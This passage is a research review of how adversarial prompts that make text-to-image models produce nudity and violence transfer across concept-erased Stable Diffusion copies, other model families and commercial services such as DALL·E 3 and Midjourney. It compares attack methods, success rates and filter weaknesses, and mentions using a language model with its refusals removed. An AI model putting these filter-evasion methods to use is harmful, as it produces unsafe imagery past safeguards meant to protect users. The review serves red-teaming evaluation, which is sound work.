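These rates are much lower than most of FLIRT's, as expected when the protections differ in kind and not just in strength. Transfer also depends on the prompt's subject, so a single rate for a pair of models would hide differences between subjects. Among ICER's targets, SLD max is the most vulnerable to transferred nudity prompts, while ESD is the most vulnerable to violent ones.

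AdvUnlearn is the most resistant target in both papers, and its results vary little with the version the prompts come from. In AutoPrompt's matrix, about one in ten prompts from each of the other versions works on it. In FLIRT's max setting, the rates are higher but also similar, with all four between 50.2% and 55.8%.

ICER does not make it entirely clear whether each target received one prompt or several per case. It counts "unique cases" that also succeed in its multi-attempt setting, in which the language model writes five candidates for each original prompt. If a target received several candidates for a case, the rates would be higher than for a single fixed prompt.

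### Do prompts from harder sources transfer better?

Within a given pair of models, it is consistently true that more prompts transfer from the harder model to the easier one than the other way round. But when lists from different sources are tested on the same target, the list from the harder source does not consistently transfer better.

In 26 of the 28 pairs of models in the three papers, transfer is higher from the harder model to the easier one than in the other direction. A model counts as harder in FLIRT if its safety guidance is stronger, and in ICER and AutoPrompt if the search succeeds against it less often. For example, ICER's search for nudity succeeded on 57.37% of its original prompts against SLD max but on only 17.60% against AdvUnlearn. The two exceptions both involve models of similar difficulty, plain and weakly guided Stable Diffusion in FLIRT and SLD max and Receler in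 ICER's violence test.

Much of the difference in transfer rates arises because ICER finds fewer prompts on models that are harder to attack, so a similar number of successful transfers gives a higher rate. For nudity, about 52 of its 300 prompts from ESD worked on AdvUnlearn (17%), and about 45 of its 132 prompts from AdvUnlearn worked on ESD (34%). Transfers between AdvUnlearn and both SLD max and Receler show the same pattern of similar counts but different rates, so ICER's results give no reason to think that prompts from AdvUnlearn are especially powerful.

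ICER's prompts from AdvUnlearn have the lowest transfer rate to each of ESD, SLD max and Receler, for both nudity and violence. AutoPrompt's results are the reverse, with the prompts from AdvUnlearn transferring best to all three targets. Only about 8 of its prompts from Receler worked on AdvUnlearn, but about 43 from AdvUnlearn worked on Receler.

AutoPrompt's small sample doesn't explain the reversal. Its search succeeded against AdvUnlearn on 61 of 200 test prompts (30.5%), and those 61 were the ones available to transfer. With that sample, the 70% rate on Receler has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, far less than the 45-point gap to ICER's 25%.

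A more likely reason is that Liu and colleagues added the same short phrase to every original nudity prompt before the writer continued it. As a control, they tested the phrase alone, which succeeded on 30.5% of the test prompts against Receler and 19.5% against AdvUnlearn, compared with 36.5% and 30.5% for the full method. Since the phrase alone achieved most of the full method's success rate on both models, prompts that succeed on AdvUnlearn because of it could easily succeed on Receler too. But the phrase can't be the whole explanation, because it succeeded only 6.5% of the time against SLD max, where 77% of the prompts from AdvUnlearn worked.

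About 10% to 11% of the successful prompts AutoPrompt found on other copies worked on AdvUnlearn, compared with 19.5% for the control, which used the phrase alone. The two tests did not use the same original prompts, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that searching on the other copies gives little or no advantage against AdvUnlearn.

The papers also judged images differently. ICER's team found that NudeNet gave many false alarms at a threshold of 0.5 and raised it to 0.8. AutoPrompt and *Prompting4Debugging* used 0.45 and counted a prompt as successful if any of three images crossed the threshold, so their success rates may include more false alarms than ICER's. *Prompting4Debugging* did have people check the flagged images, and found fewer false alarms for its own prompts than for those from the simpler methods it compared them with.

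#### The exceptions in FLIRT

FLIRT's results for the strong setting fit the idea that prompts found on harder-to-attack models transfer better, but its results for the max setting don't. Prompts from the max setting transfer less well than those from the strong setting to every target they share, and less well than those from the plain model to the other three guided copies. Prompts from the weak setting do worse than those from the plain model on the medium, strong and max targets.

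Repetition in the prompt lists fits these results better than difficulty does. The average share of distinct prompts was 30.8% for the medium setting, 38.1% for strong, 57.1% for plain, 71.6% for weak and 88.8% for max. More repetitive lists transferred better on every target, except that the strong list did better than the medium list on the plain and weak targets and almost as well on max.

This makes sense because FLIRT keeps repeating a very reliable prompt once it finds one, and such a prompt is also likely to work on a closely related model. Against the max version, only 41.0% of the prompts succeeded, and the search seems never to have settled on a reliable prompt, so its list may contain more ideas, many of them less reliable. The evidence is limited because there are only five lists, and the repetition figures average three runs while the transfer test used one. Still, counting each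 distinct prompt once could change the ranking of the sources.

#### Prompts that work on every copy

ICER's paper gives a different argument for finding prompts on models that are hard to attack. Of the prompts it found on AdvUnlearn, 14.39% for nudity and 19.51% for violence work on all four versions, the highest share from any source model for each subject. The paper concludes that overcoming stronger protection produces more robust prompts.

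However, the comparison favours AdvUnlearn, because a prompt that works on all four copies must succeed on AdvUnlearn, the most difficult target, and every prompt on AdvUnlearn's own list has already done that. A fairer comparison includes only the prompts from the other lists that also succeed on AdvUnlearn. For nudity, about 46% of these prompts from ESD, 38% from SLD max and 82% from Receler work on all four copies, compared with 14% from AdvUnlearn's list. For violence, the figures are about 27%, 52% and 20%, compared with just under 20%.

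AdvUnlearn's list is also short, with about 19 prompts for nudity and 16 for violence. Each of the other lists contains 24 to 28 prompts for nudity. A developer who wants a test set that works across many protections would do better to collect prompts from several sources than to search only against the hardest protection.

### A common ability behind different protections

If an erased model produces an image that the judge correctly labels unsafe, the model can still generate that content. The transfer results also show that the same prompt can sometimes get past very different protections. ICER's 19 nudity prompts from AdvUnlearn also succeeded against guidance, a retrained denoiser and a denoiser with added modules. These protections act at different points, so a flaw in one of them can't explain all the successes. The ability to generate the content comes from the original Stable Diffusion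 1.4, and ICER's paper likewise concludes that such defences leave that ability largely intact.

Experiments without adversarial prompts also support this. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025), the original model ran the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps, and a model with the concept erased finished the picture. Models erased with RECE and STEREO, which resist adversarial prompts much better than ESD, still reproduced the concept after the original model had run 5 and 10 steps respectively. The unfinished picture contains some information about the concept, which makes the task easier than starting from pure noise, but a model that retained nothing of the concept shouldn't be able to complete the picture correctly.

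*Erased or Dormant?* (2025) lightly retrained models that had objects erased with ESD or UCE, another erasure method, and the models could again generate those objects in high quality. This suggests that the models had retained the objects, but the result is convincing only to the extent that the retraining was too brief to teach them again.

Shin, Na and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, found that several erased copies respond to the same internal representation of nudity. They made four copies with the erasure method DUO, each at a different strength. They used unsafe images and one of the copies to learn an embedding, a set of numbers that stands for the concept in place of a written word. They then put this embedding into SLD's guidance formula on the other copies to steer images away from the concept.

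On the copy with the lightest erasure, guidance with an ordinary written description produced safe images for 48% of 95 adversarial prompts. The embedding from the other copy raised this to 91%, close to the 94% for an embedding learned on the tested copy itself. The transferred embedding also made plain Stable Diffusion 1.4 generate a harmful image. This suggests that erasure had weakened the link between the usual words and the concept without removing the concept. But all four copies used the same erasure method, and the demonstration on the plain model did not measure how often the embedding produces harmful images.

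Embeddings seem to transfer less easily across different erasure methods. In *Probing Unlearned Diffusion Models*, Han, Yang and colleagues (2024) learned embeddings for a public figure from the original model and from copies with four kinds of erasure. The embeddings from each model formed a separate cluster, and the paper reports that inputs learned on one erased model often fail on others.

Han and colleagues suggest that erasure mainly blocks inputs close to the concept's usual name. A search on the original model tends to stay near that name, so the inputs it finds stop working after erasure, while inputs further away may survive. They report that a search designed to move away from the name found embeddings that worked across several erasure methods, even though it used only the original, unprotected model.

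This explanation would also fit the moderate transfer rates in the ICER and AutoPrompt matrices. The modified versions still share the ability to generate unsafe images, but each protection blocks different ways of triggering it, so a prompt that gets past one protection often fails against another.

### Limits of the evidence for unrelated models

The copies of Stable Diffusion 1.4 have the same training images and decoder, and all but AdvUnlearn's have the same text encoder. Some also keep the original denoiser, while others modify it. Prompts could therefore transfer among these copies even if the copies shared no weakness with an unrelated generator. Because these parts hardly vary, the matrix can't show which of them causes transfer, or whether the prompts' ordinary meaning does.

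Even switching to a newer version of Stable Diffusion lowers the prompts' success rates. *To Generate or Not?* tested prompts found on an ESD copy of version 1.4 against versions 1.4, 2.0 and 2.1. They succeeded less often on both newer versions, and least often on 2.0. The paper attributes the drop on 2.0 to strict filtering of its training images, but 2.0 also has a different text encoder, so the test can't separate the effects of the two changes.

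Unlike the other copies in *Prompting4Debugging*, the copy of version 2.0 also has a negative prompt. This matrix therefore changes both how well a target is protected and how closely it is related to the source, and protection can evidently matter as much as relatedness. Prompts from ESD succeeded 62% of the time on version 2.0 and at least 95% of the time on the two SLD copies, but the gap may not be due to relatedness alone. Prompts from SLD strong did about equally badly on version 2.0 (18%) and ESD (19%), although ESD is a much closer relative of their source. Prompts from SLD max did better on version 2.0 (31%) than on ESD (18%).

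## Transfer between different families of open models

Models from different families don't share weights, and they often differ in their text encoders, denoisers and training data. A prompt that transfers between them therefore can't depend on weights copied from a common original, as it could with the versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4. But many developers reuse the same text encoders, so the models are often not fully separate.

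| Model | Text encoder | Disclosed training data |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | CLIP ViT-L | Subsets of LAION-5B |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | OpenCLIP ViT-H | LAION-5B, filtered for sexual images |
| Stable Diffusion XL | CLIP ViT-L, OpenCLIP ViT-bigG | Not disclosed in detail |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | CLIP ViT-L, OpenCLIP ViT-bigG, T5-XXL | Not disclosed in detail |
| FLUX.1 | CLIP ViT-L, T5-XXL | Not disclosed in detail |
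| Qwen-Image (2025) | Qwen2.5-VL | Not disclosed in detail |

Model cards, the descriptions that developers publish with their models, list the encoders of the oldest versions, CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-4* and Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 2.1*. OpenCLIP is an open reproduction of CLIP. T5 is a language model that Google trained only on text, and Qwen2.5-VL is a language model that can also process images.

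LAION-5B, a public collection of billions of captioned web images, contains adult material, according to the model card for an early release, CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1*. Developers of newer models usually don't describe their training data in detail, according to Ziv and Sharif's *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026). Nobody outside the companies can tell how many training images most pairs of models share.

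Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 all use the CLIP encoder from Stable Diffusion 1.4 alongside other encoders. CLIP has a smaller role in FLUX.1, where it supplies only a summary of the whole prompt and T5 represents the individual words. Testing transfer from Stable Diffusion 1.4 to any of these models therefore reduces the influence of the shared encoder but doesn't remove it. Qwen-Image would be a cleaner target because it doesn't use CLIP.

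The denoisers differ more. Older versions of Stable Diffusion use a U-Net, a network that repeatedly shrinks and enlarges the image. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX use transformers that process the words and pieces of the image together. These newer models also learn a different task. During training, a clean image x₀ and random noise x₁ are mixed in a straight line,

z = (1 − σ) · x₀ + σ · x₁

where σ is the share of noise, and the network learns to predict the direction from the noise back to the image. A quirk of version 1.4's denoiser is therefore unlikely to reappear in these models.

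### From Stable Diffusion 1.4 to Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX

*Metaphor-based Jailbreak Attacks on Text-to-Image Models* reports one of the more direct tests of transfer between families. The researchers searched for prompts using Stable Diffusion 1.4 with a prompt filter and an image filter. The search used feedback on whether the filters blocked a prompt and, if not, how closely the image matched the original unsafe request. It started from 100 requests on each of four subjects and needed about eight attempts per request. The researchers then ran the finished prompts unchanged on Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX with the same two filters.

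The table shows the percentage of all prompts that produced an unsafe image. The first number in each cell comes from a classifier (NudeNet for sexual images and Q16 for the rest), and the second from a vision-language model.

| Subject | SD 1.4 (source) | SD 3 | FLUX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 68 / 75 | 47 / 50 | 51 / 43 |
| Violent | 91 / 93 | 90 / 92 | 93 / 89 |
| Disturbing | 84 / 82 | 80 / 81 | 78 / 76 |
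| Illegal | 69 / 72 | 58 / 68 | 52 / 70 |

The paper says that success rates fell slightly on the new models but stayed above 50%. This is true for three subjects, but the success rate for sexual prompts was only 43% to 51%. For violent and disturbing prompts, no rate fell by more than 6 percentage points, which is within the margin of error for 100 prompts. For illegal activities on FLUX, the rate fell by 17 points as judged by Q16 but by 2 as judged by the vision-language model.

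For sexual prompts, the image filter may explain the fall better than the paper's own explanation, which is that the models differ in how well they infer implied meaning. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, 99% of these prompts got past both filters, compared with 80% on Stable Diffusion 3 and 81% on FLUX. The prompt filter received the same text each time, so the image filter must have blocked nearly all of the additional cases. If those blocked pictures were sexual, the unfiltered rates according to NudeNet would be about 66% on Stable Diffusion 3 and 69% on FLUX, close to the 68% on the source model. According to the vision-language model, some of the fall would remain. The newer models may have interpreted many of these prompts correctly and drawn pictures that the filter detected more easily.

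Luck probably contributed too, because the search favoured prompts whose pictures had passed the image filter on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and the paper doesn't report retesting those prompts on that model. On both Stable Diffusion 1.4 and FLUX, the paper shows that the same prompt can produce nudity with some random seeds and not with others.

Liu and colleagues also tried AutoPrompt on Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and FLUX.1-dev, but they show only sample images, not success rates. They appear to have run a new search on each model, since they emphasise that the method works on new designs without adaptation. These results therefore don't measure the transfer of fixed prompts. The only transfer they report between families is from Stable Diffusion 3.5 to commercial services. They use "zero-shot transferability" mainly to mean the trained writer's ability to handle new starting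 prompts.

### Equal rates and shared failures

The percentages for Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX measure how often each model produced an unsafe image across all the prompts, including those that never worked on the source model. They are not quite transfer rates, because they don't show whether the prompts that worked on the source model also worked on these two.

Suppose researchers run 100 prompts on two models, and each model produces an unsafe image for 30 of them. The results might look like this:

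| | Unsafe on model B | Safe on model B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe on model A | 27 | 3 |
| Safe on model A | 3 | 67 |

Or they might look like this:

| | Unsafe on model B | Safe on model B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe on model A | 9 | 21 |
| Safe on model A | 21 | 49 |

In both tables, each model has an unsafe rate of 30%, but the transfer rate from A to B is 27 out of 30 (90%) in one and 9 out of 30 (30%) in the other. The 30% transfer rate is the same as model B's rate for the whole list, so in that table, knowing that a prompt worked on A doesn't help predict whether it will work on B.

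When a paper publishes only the totals for each model, a reader can still calculate limits on the transfer rate. If a of n prompts succeed on one model and b succeed on another, the number that succeed on both is at least a + b − n (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of a and b. For sexual prompts, NudeNet counted 68 successes out of 100 on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 47 on Stable Diffusion 3. Between 15 and 47 prompts therefore worked on both, so the transfer rate from Stable Diffusion 1.4 to Stable Diffusion 3 is between 22% and 69%. For violent prompts the limits are much tighter, 89% to 99%, but only because nearly every prompt worked on both models.

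A large overlap doesn't prove that the models share a particular weakness either. Suppose 50 of the 100 prompts are explicit and the other 50 are mild. Each model produces an unsafe image for 60% of the explicit prompts, independently of the other model, and for none of the mild ones. Each model's overall rate is still 30%, but 18 of the 30 prompts that succeed on one model also succeed on the other, so the transfer rate is 60%. The only thing the models share here is that both produce unsafe images for explicit prompts. To find a more specific connection, researchers would have to compare prompts that are about equally explicit.

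Random noise, by contrast, lowers the overlap, so the source's retest rate is a better benchmark than 100%.

### Fixed prompt sets on many models

Benchmarks that test many models on the same requests seem well suited to measuring overlap. *JailbreakDiffBench* (Jin, Weng and colleagues, 2025) applied five existing methods for writing adversarial prompts to 400 harmful requests and reported results for seven open models. All seven had the same filters, GPT-4o-mini for prompts and a classifier for images. GPT-4o judged the images that got through.

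Five annotators then labelled the images by majority vote, and a success counted only if they and *JailbreakDiffBench*'s automatic judge agreed. The table gives the number of these confirmed successes out of 400, calculated from the published percentages. It omits the fifth method, Ring-A-Bell, which had at most two successes on any model.

| Model | SneakyPrompt | MMA | PGJ | DACA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
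| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 27 | 19 | 22 | 32 |
| Stable Diffusion XL 0.9 | 25 | 20 | 12 | 17 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo | 31 | 19 | 16 | 23 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 28 | 17 | 22 | 29 |
| Hunyuan-DiT | 33 | 16 | 5 | 28 |
| CogView3-Plus | 33 | 20 | 11 | 24 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 32 | 17 | 11 | 18 |

SneakyPrompt and MMA each had strikingly similar success totals across the models, even though the models come from several developers and have different designs. But the totals give almost no information about whether the same requests succeeded on different models. SneakyPrompt had 27 successes on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 32 on FLUX.1-dev, so anywhere from 0 to 27 requests could have succeeded on both. If the successes were unrelated, about two requests would succeed on both by chance.

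The filters also seem to explain much of the similarity between the models' totals. With SneakyPrompt and MMA, GPT-4o judged every picture that passed both filters to be harmful, on all seven models, so the number of successes was the number of pictures that passed. Because the same strict prompt filter stopped most prompts before they reached any of the models, similar totals are to be expected.

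The generator matters more for PGJ and DACA, which use language models to write readable prompts. On each model, about half of these prompts got through both filters, but only a small fraction produced harmful pictures. PGJ succeeded 22 times on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 5 times on Hunyuan-DiT, a difference too large to be due to chance. Jin and colleagues conclude that Stable Diffusion 1.5 and XL tend to be more vulnerable than newer models, but the ranking depends on the method, since SneakyPrompt had its fewest successes on those two.

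The benchmark doesn't specify whether every model received the same adversarial prompts or different ones derived from the same 400 requests. SneakyPrompt learns from the generator's responses, so running it separately on each model would produce different prompts. Publishing the exact prompts and the result for each one would settle the question.

The choice of requests also affects overlap. The Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX test drew its requests from I2P, a widely used set of 4,703 prompts. When Jin and colleagues had people relabel I2P, the annotators classed 36.3% of the prompts as safe or irrelevant. Such prompts can make unrelated models look similar. If researchers add 100 harmless prompts to the second example above, each model still has 30 successes and 9 still coincide. But with 200 prompts, chance would predict only 4.5 shared successes, so the overlap appears to be twice what chance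 would produce.

### Fast models and their teachers

Developers often release a faster version of a model by training a "student" to reproduce in one to four steps what the original model, the "teacher", does in dozens. The two are closely related, since the student usually has the same design and starts from the teacher's weights. If even these models respond differently to the same prompts, it is not surprising that some unsafe prompts found on one model family fail on another.

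Ziv and Sharif ran the same 1,000 sexual prompts on two pairs of teacher and student models and generated five images per prompt. One pair was Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and its published student, Turbo. The other was FLUX.1-dev and a student that they trained themselves. NudeNet flagged 24.3% of images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and 32.3% from Turbo. For FLUX.1-dev and its student, the figures were 25.6% and 32.8%. Both students also scored as less safe on a second classifier.

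Making a model faster had mixed effects on the unsafe rate for violence. On a different set of prompts, Q16 flagged more images from the FLUX student than from its teacher (59.7% versus 54.6%), but fewer from Turbo than from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large (56.4% versus 62.3%).

The paper compares the models on the same prompts but reports only overall rates. At least one of the five images was unsafe for 52.4% of the sexual prompts on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and 58.7% on Turbo. Given these rates, anywhere from 21% to 100% of the prompts that worked on Large could also have worked on Turbo. The true figure is probably towards the upper end, because Turbo was trained to imitate Large.

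The unmodified Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and FLUX.1-dev had similar rates for the same sexual prompts, 52.4% and 55.7%, but Ziv and Sharif caution against comparing families directly because each model ran at its own recommended settings. Reducing FLUX.1-dev from 50 steps to 16 was enough to raise the share of images that NudeNet flagged from 25.6% to 28.1%. A transfer study should therefore report the number of steps for the source and the target.

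### Readable prompts and strings fitted to one encoder

Some searches produce ordinary sentences, while others produce strings of words and fragments that make little sense to a person. One measure of this difference is perplexity, which is high when a language model predicts a text poorly. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, the average perplexity was 167 for AutoPrompt's prompts and 11,646 for Ring-A-Bell's.

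There is a good reason to expect readable prompts to transfer better. A search that uses a text encoder directly looks for a string x whose encoding is close to that of an unsafe description u:

E₁(x) ≈ E₁(u)

Here E₁ is the source model's encoder. The search does not require E₂(x) ≈ E₂(u) for another encoder E₂, which may split the text into different tokens and will have learned different embeddings for them. Both encoders learned the meaning of a readable description from ordinary language, so both should represent it in a way that leads to a similar picture.

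The evidence for this is weaker than the argument for it. The test on Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX shows that readable prompts can transfer between families, but it gives no success rates for unreadable strings on either model. The only results for those strings are samples from FLUX, where the filters blocked several of the strings.

Ring-A-Bell writes its prompts by targeting a text encoder rather than a particular image generator. Ziv and Sharif ran these prompts on three fast models without concept erasure or outside filters. NudeNet flagged 84.7% of the images from FLUX Schnell, 83.8% from the FLUX student and 72.6% from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo. They also tested UnlearnDiffAtk, which had higher rates on all three models, but it fits its prompts to each model separately, so its results don't measure transfer.

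Ring-A-Bell may have succeeded by exploiting an encoder that all three models share, CLIP ViT-L, so its success doesn't necessarily show that a quirk of one encoder transfers to another. Its prompts may also work because they contain ordinary explicit words. When Liu and colleagues rejected every prompt containing a word from a list of banned terms, Ring-A-Bell's success rate for nudity fell to between 0.5% and 2.5% on four protected versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4. This suggests that most of its prompts contained such words.

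Jin and colleagues' tests of prompt filters also suggest that the readable words in these strings carry much of the meaning. They used prompts from MMA, another method that works on the text encoder, with and without their non-dictionary words. GPT-4o flagged 99.1% of the original prompts and 87.5% of those with the non-dictionary words removed. An image generator could also respond to the remaining words, whichever encoder it uses.

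MMA's results on the seven open models fit this explanation. It had 19 successes on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 20 on CogView3-Plus, which uses T5 instead of a CLIP encoder. But these results come from the few prompts that passed a strict filter, which may not be typical. Running the original and cleaned versions of the prompts without filters, on models with and without the source model's encoder, would show whether the unreadable parts transfer at all.

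## Transfer from open models to commercial services

Some commercial services host open models and add their own filters. Researchers can run the same prompts on their own unfiltered copy of the model and work out which prompts failed because of the filters. Other services run closed models, which nobody outside the company can download, so researchers can't make this comparison, and a prompt that produces nothing harmful may have failed at any stage.

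### Open models behind commercial filters

*GenBreak* tested its prompts on three services. Leonardo.Ai ran FLUX.1-dev, and fal.ai ran FLUX.1-schnell, a faster model from the same family. The third was Stability AI's Stable Image Core, and the paper doesn't name the model behind it. The team picked 100 prompts at random for each method and subject and sent each prompt once. A prompt counted as successful if the service returned an image and automated classifiers gave it an average harm score above 0.5.

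The table shows the nudity results for GenBreak and two older methods. CRT (curiosity-driven red teaming) trains a model to write prompts and rewards it for variety. ART looks for prompts that seem harmless.

| Service | Method | Passed the filters | Harmful image | Harmful share of those that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leonardo.Ai | GenBreak | 80% | 70% | 88% |
| | ART | 89% | 6% | 7% |
| | CRT | 2% | 0% | 0% |
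| fal.ai | GenBreak | 42% | 30% | 71% |
| | ART | 97% | 3% | 3% |
| | CRT | 55% | 22% | 40% |
| Stability AI | GenBreak | 95% | 47% | 49% |
| | ART | 93% | 0% | 0% |
| | CRT | 60% | 0% | 0% |

Most of the gap between Leonardo.Ai and fal.ai comes from their filters. If fal.ai had let through 80% of GenBreak's prompts, and 71% of those had still produced harmful images, its rate would have been about 57% instead of 30%. Stability AI's filters stopped very little, but half of the images it returned fell below the harm threshold. Their average score was 0.45, so a slightly different threshold might have changed its 47% rate considerably.

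These percentages are not quite transfer rates, because the team drew the prompts from everything its writer produced, including prompts that had failed on the source model. The paper doesn't specify whether the prompts for the services came from the writer trained on Stable Diffusion 2.1 or the one trained on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. On Stable Diffusion 2.1 with filters, 60.8% of GenBreak's nudity prompts succeeded, so if the prompts came from that model's writer, about 61 of the 100 had worked on the source. The transfer rate would then lie between 51% and 100% for Leonardo.Ai, between 0% and 49% for fal.ai, and between 13% and 77% for Stability AI.

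The results also call for caution because the classifiers that scored the services' images had supplied the reward when the team trained the writer. The writer may have learned to exploit their mistakes. The average score on Leonardo.Ai was 0.81, so borderline images probably don't explain the 70%. Images that fool several classifiers at once still could, and only a human check could rule them out.

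### Passing a filter and producing harm

On Leonardo.Ai, 89% of ART's nudity prompts passed the filters, but only 6% produced a harmful image. Such prompts pass because they look harmless, and most of the resulting images are harmless too. Ranking the methods only by how many prompts passed would put ART above GenBreak on both Leonardo.Ai and fal.ai.

That seems to conflict with the success rates of 56% to 63% that *ART* reports on open models. Much of the difference comes from the two papers' different ways of counting successes. In *ART*'s tests, a prompt succeeded if any of six image classifiers flagged any of five images. Among 1,185 images from *ART*'s violence prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the classifier Q16 flagged 400, while Stable Diffusion's own image filter flagged only 24. Even ordinary photo captions counted as successes 6% of the time.

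Under GenBreak's stricter count, ART's prompts did no better on the open source model than on the commercial services. On filtered Stable Diffusion 2.1, none of its nudity prompts and 4.6% of its violence prompts succeeded. The violence prompts succeeded 6% of the time on Leonardo.Ai and 8% on fal.ai. The low rates on the services are therefore little evidence about transfer, because the prompts rarely worked on the source model either.

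CRT's results show that a commercial service can also be easier to attack than a filtered open model. Nearly all of its prompts contain explicit words, and on filtered Stable Diffusion 2.1 only 0.2% of them succeeded for violence and 2.9% for hate. On fal.ai, 74% succeeded for violence and 90% for hate, compared with 80% and 75% for GenBreak. fal.ai let through at least 99% of both methods' prompts on these subjects, and FLUX.1-schnell drew what the words described, so the prompts' ordinary meaning is enough to explain the high rates. Stability AI did not check for violence or hate when the team ran its tests, and *GenBreak* left those subjects out of its results for that service.

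### Claims about closed models

Three papers report unsafe images from closed models. AutoPrompt, by Liu and colleagues, and the paper that introduced the ICER search both used prompts transferred from open models. *Red-Teaming Text-to-Image Systems by Rule-based Preference Modeling*, by Cao, Miao and colleagues (2025), instead describes a new search on the service itself.

| Source | Service | Prompts | Sample | Judge | Result |
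|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICER's paper | DALL·E 3 | Carried over from Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 128 prompts, or perhaps 104 | Not stated | 35.58% |
| ICER's paper | Midjourney | Carried over from Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 128 prompts, or perhaps 104 | Not stated | 41.35% |
| Liu and colleagues | Midjourney, Leonardo.Ai | Carried over from Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Example images | – | No rate |
| Cao and colleagues | DALL·E 3 | New search | 10 starting prompts, 30 images each | NudeNet | 31.33% of images |

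ICER's figures are the strongest evidence that fixed prompts can transfer from an open model to a closed one. However, the prompts were highly selected, as each had already worked on four protected copies of Stable Diffusion 1.4. The sample size is also uncertain, because the paper reports 128 prompts but both percentages fit 104, with 37 successes on DALL·E 3 and 43 on Midjourney. If the other 24 prompts were failures left out of the count, the rates would be 29% and 34%.

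In the same paper, 100% of these prompts succeeded on FLUX, 87% on Stable Diffusion XL and 80% on Stable Diffusion 3, which are open models from other families. The paper also tested 61 prompts from Ring-A-Bell, which are mostly unreadable strings. At least 98% succeeded on each of the three open models, but only 8% on DALL·E 3 and 3% on Midjourney. ICER's paper concludes that commercial filters catch unnatural text more easily than fluent text. This is plausible, but the results don't include the share of prompts that passed the filters, so the difference may come from the closed generators themselves.

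ICER also beat every other method on both closed services, where the others reached 8% to 16% on DALL·E 3 and 3% to 23% on Midjourney. Part of ICER's lead may come from the selection of its prompts, which had to work on all four protected copies. The paper doesn't mention this requirement for the other methods. A fairer test would apply the same selection to every method and add ordinary prompts on the same theme.

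AutoPrompt's examples show that some prompts written for Stable Diffusion 3.5 also worked on Midjourney and Leonardo.Ai. AutoPrompt doesn't report how many prompts were tried, so the examples don't show how often this happened.

The 31.33% from Cao and colleagues comes from a search that used feedback from DALL·E 3 itself, so it is not a transfer rate. Their method, RPG-RT, has a language model rewrite each starting prompt 30 times and submits the results to the target service, which may refuse, return a safe image or return an unsafe one. These responses become training data for the language model, which then tries again. The result shows that this search could find prompts that worked on DALL·E 3, but not whether prompts from an open model would have worked there.

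Its sample is also effectively smaller than 300 images, because all of them came from ten starting prompts. The rate corresponds to 94 of the 300. Its margin of error would be about 5 percentage points if the images were independent, but about 29 points if all 30 images from each starting prompt succeeded or failed together.

*ART* tested transfer in the opposite direction, from closed services to an open model. Its comparison included 231 published prompts from Groot, an automated rewriting method designed for DALL·E 3 and Midjourney. Text classifiers rated 101 of them as safe, and *ART* ran these on unfiltered Stable Diffusion 1.5. Of the 101, 70 produced at least one flagged image in five attempts, compared with 16 of 248 ordinary captions. Some of Groot's prompts may not have worked on the closed services, and the count is ART's lenient one. Still, the result fits the pattern among the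 protected copies of Stable Diffusion, where prompts transferred more readily from harder models to easier ones.

### Re-testing older methods

Kharlapenko and colleagues tested how well earlier methods work on recent services. Their largest transfer test used prompts from DREAM, a method that learns a distribution of prompts instead of editing them one at a time. DREAM's developers had released prompts found on Stable Diffusion 1.5, half of them with a text filter in place and half with an image filter. The team ran 1,024 prompts from each half on commercial services, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. About 16 of the 2,048 prompts (0.8%) succeeded on DALL·E 3, and none succeeded on GPT-Image-2.

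This is the closest the paper comes to testing whether fixed prompts transfer. With no successes in 2,048 independent attempts, the true success rate on GPT-Image-2 is probably below 0.15%, although that limit is less certain if the prompts were similar to each other. The team didn't report rerunning the prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.5, so the share that still worked there is unknown.

Three other methods did very well on open models but failed completely on DALL·E 3. In the team's reproductions, SneakyPrompt succeeded 100% of the time and MACPrompt 92% of the time on Stable Diffusion with strong safety guidance, and PGJ reached 96% on Stable Diffusion XL. On DALL·E 3, human reviewers found no successes for any of the three. The methods' own judges also found none, so stricter judging can't explain the drop.

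These three zeros may not measure transfer, because it is unclear from the paper whether the team tested the finished prompts on DALL·E 3 or ran each method again there. If it tested the finished prompts, they failed to transfer. If it ran the methods again, they failed even with feedback from DALL·E 3, which is a worse result for the methods but doesn't test transfer.

The team also compared its own method with imperfect reproductions of PGJ and MACPrompt. PGJ's original prompts were not public, and GPT-4, which its developers had used to rewrite prompts, now refuses the task, so the team used an open language model with its refusals removed. It rebuilt MACPrompt from the published description. Both reproductions came within 4 percentage points of the reported rates on open models, so they probably worked, but they may still have been weaker than the originals on a closed service.

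RPG-RT did little better when Kharlapenko and colleagues ran it again on DALL·E 3. The ten starting prompts from the original experiment were not public, so the team used 33 others from the same project. NudeNet flagged at least one image for 17 of the 33 prompts, but Gemini found only 3 unsafe images among the 990, or 0.3%. Using Gemini as the judge during training raised the rate to 1.7%. The method found nothing when the team switched to simpler starting prompts.

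NudeNet's false alarms could account for much of that difference. If it wrongly flags just 1% of acceptable images, a harmless prompt used to generate 30 images has a 26% chance of counting as a success. But false alarms at that rate can't explain the original result, in which NudeNet flagged 31% of all images. Perhaps the original ten starting prompts were unusually good, or DALL·E 3 had become stricter by the time of the re-test. The language model could also have learned to write prompts whose images NudeNet wrongly flags.

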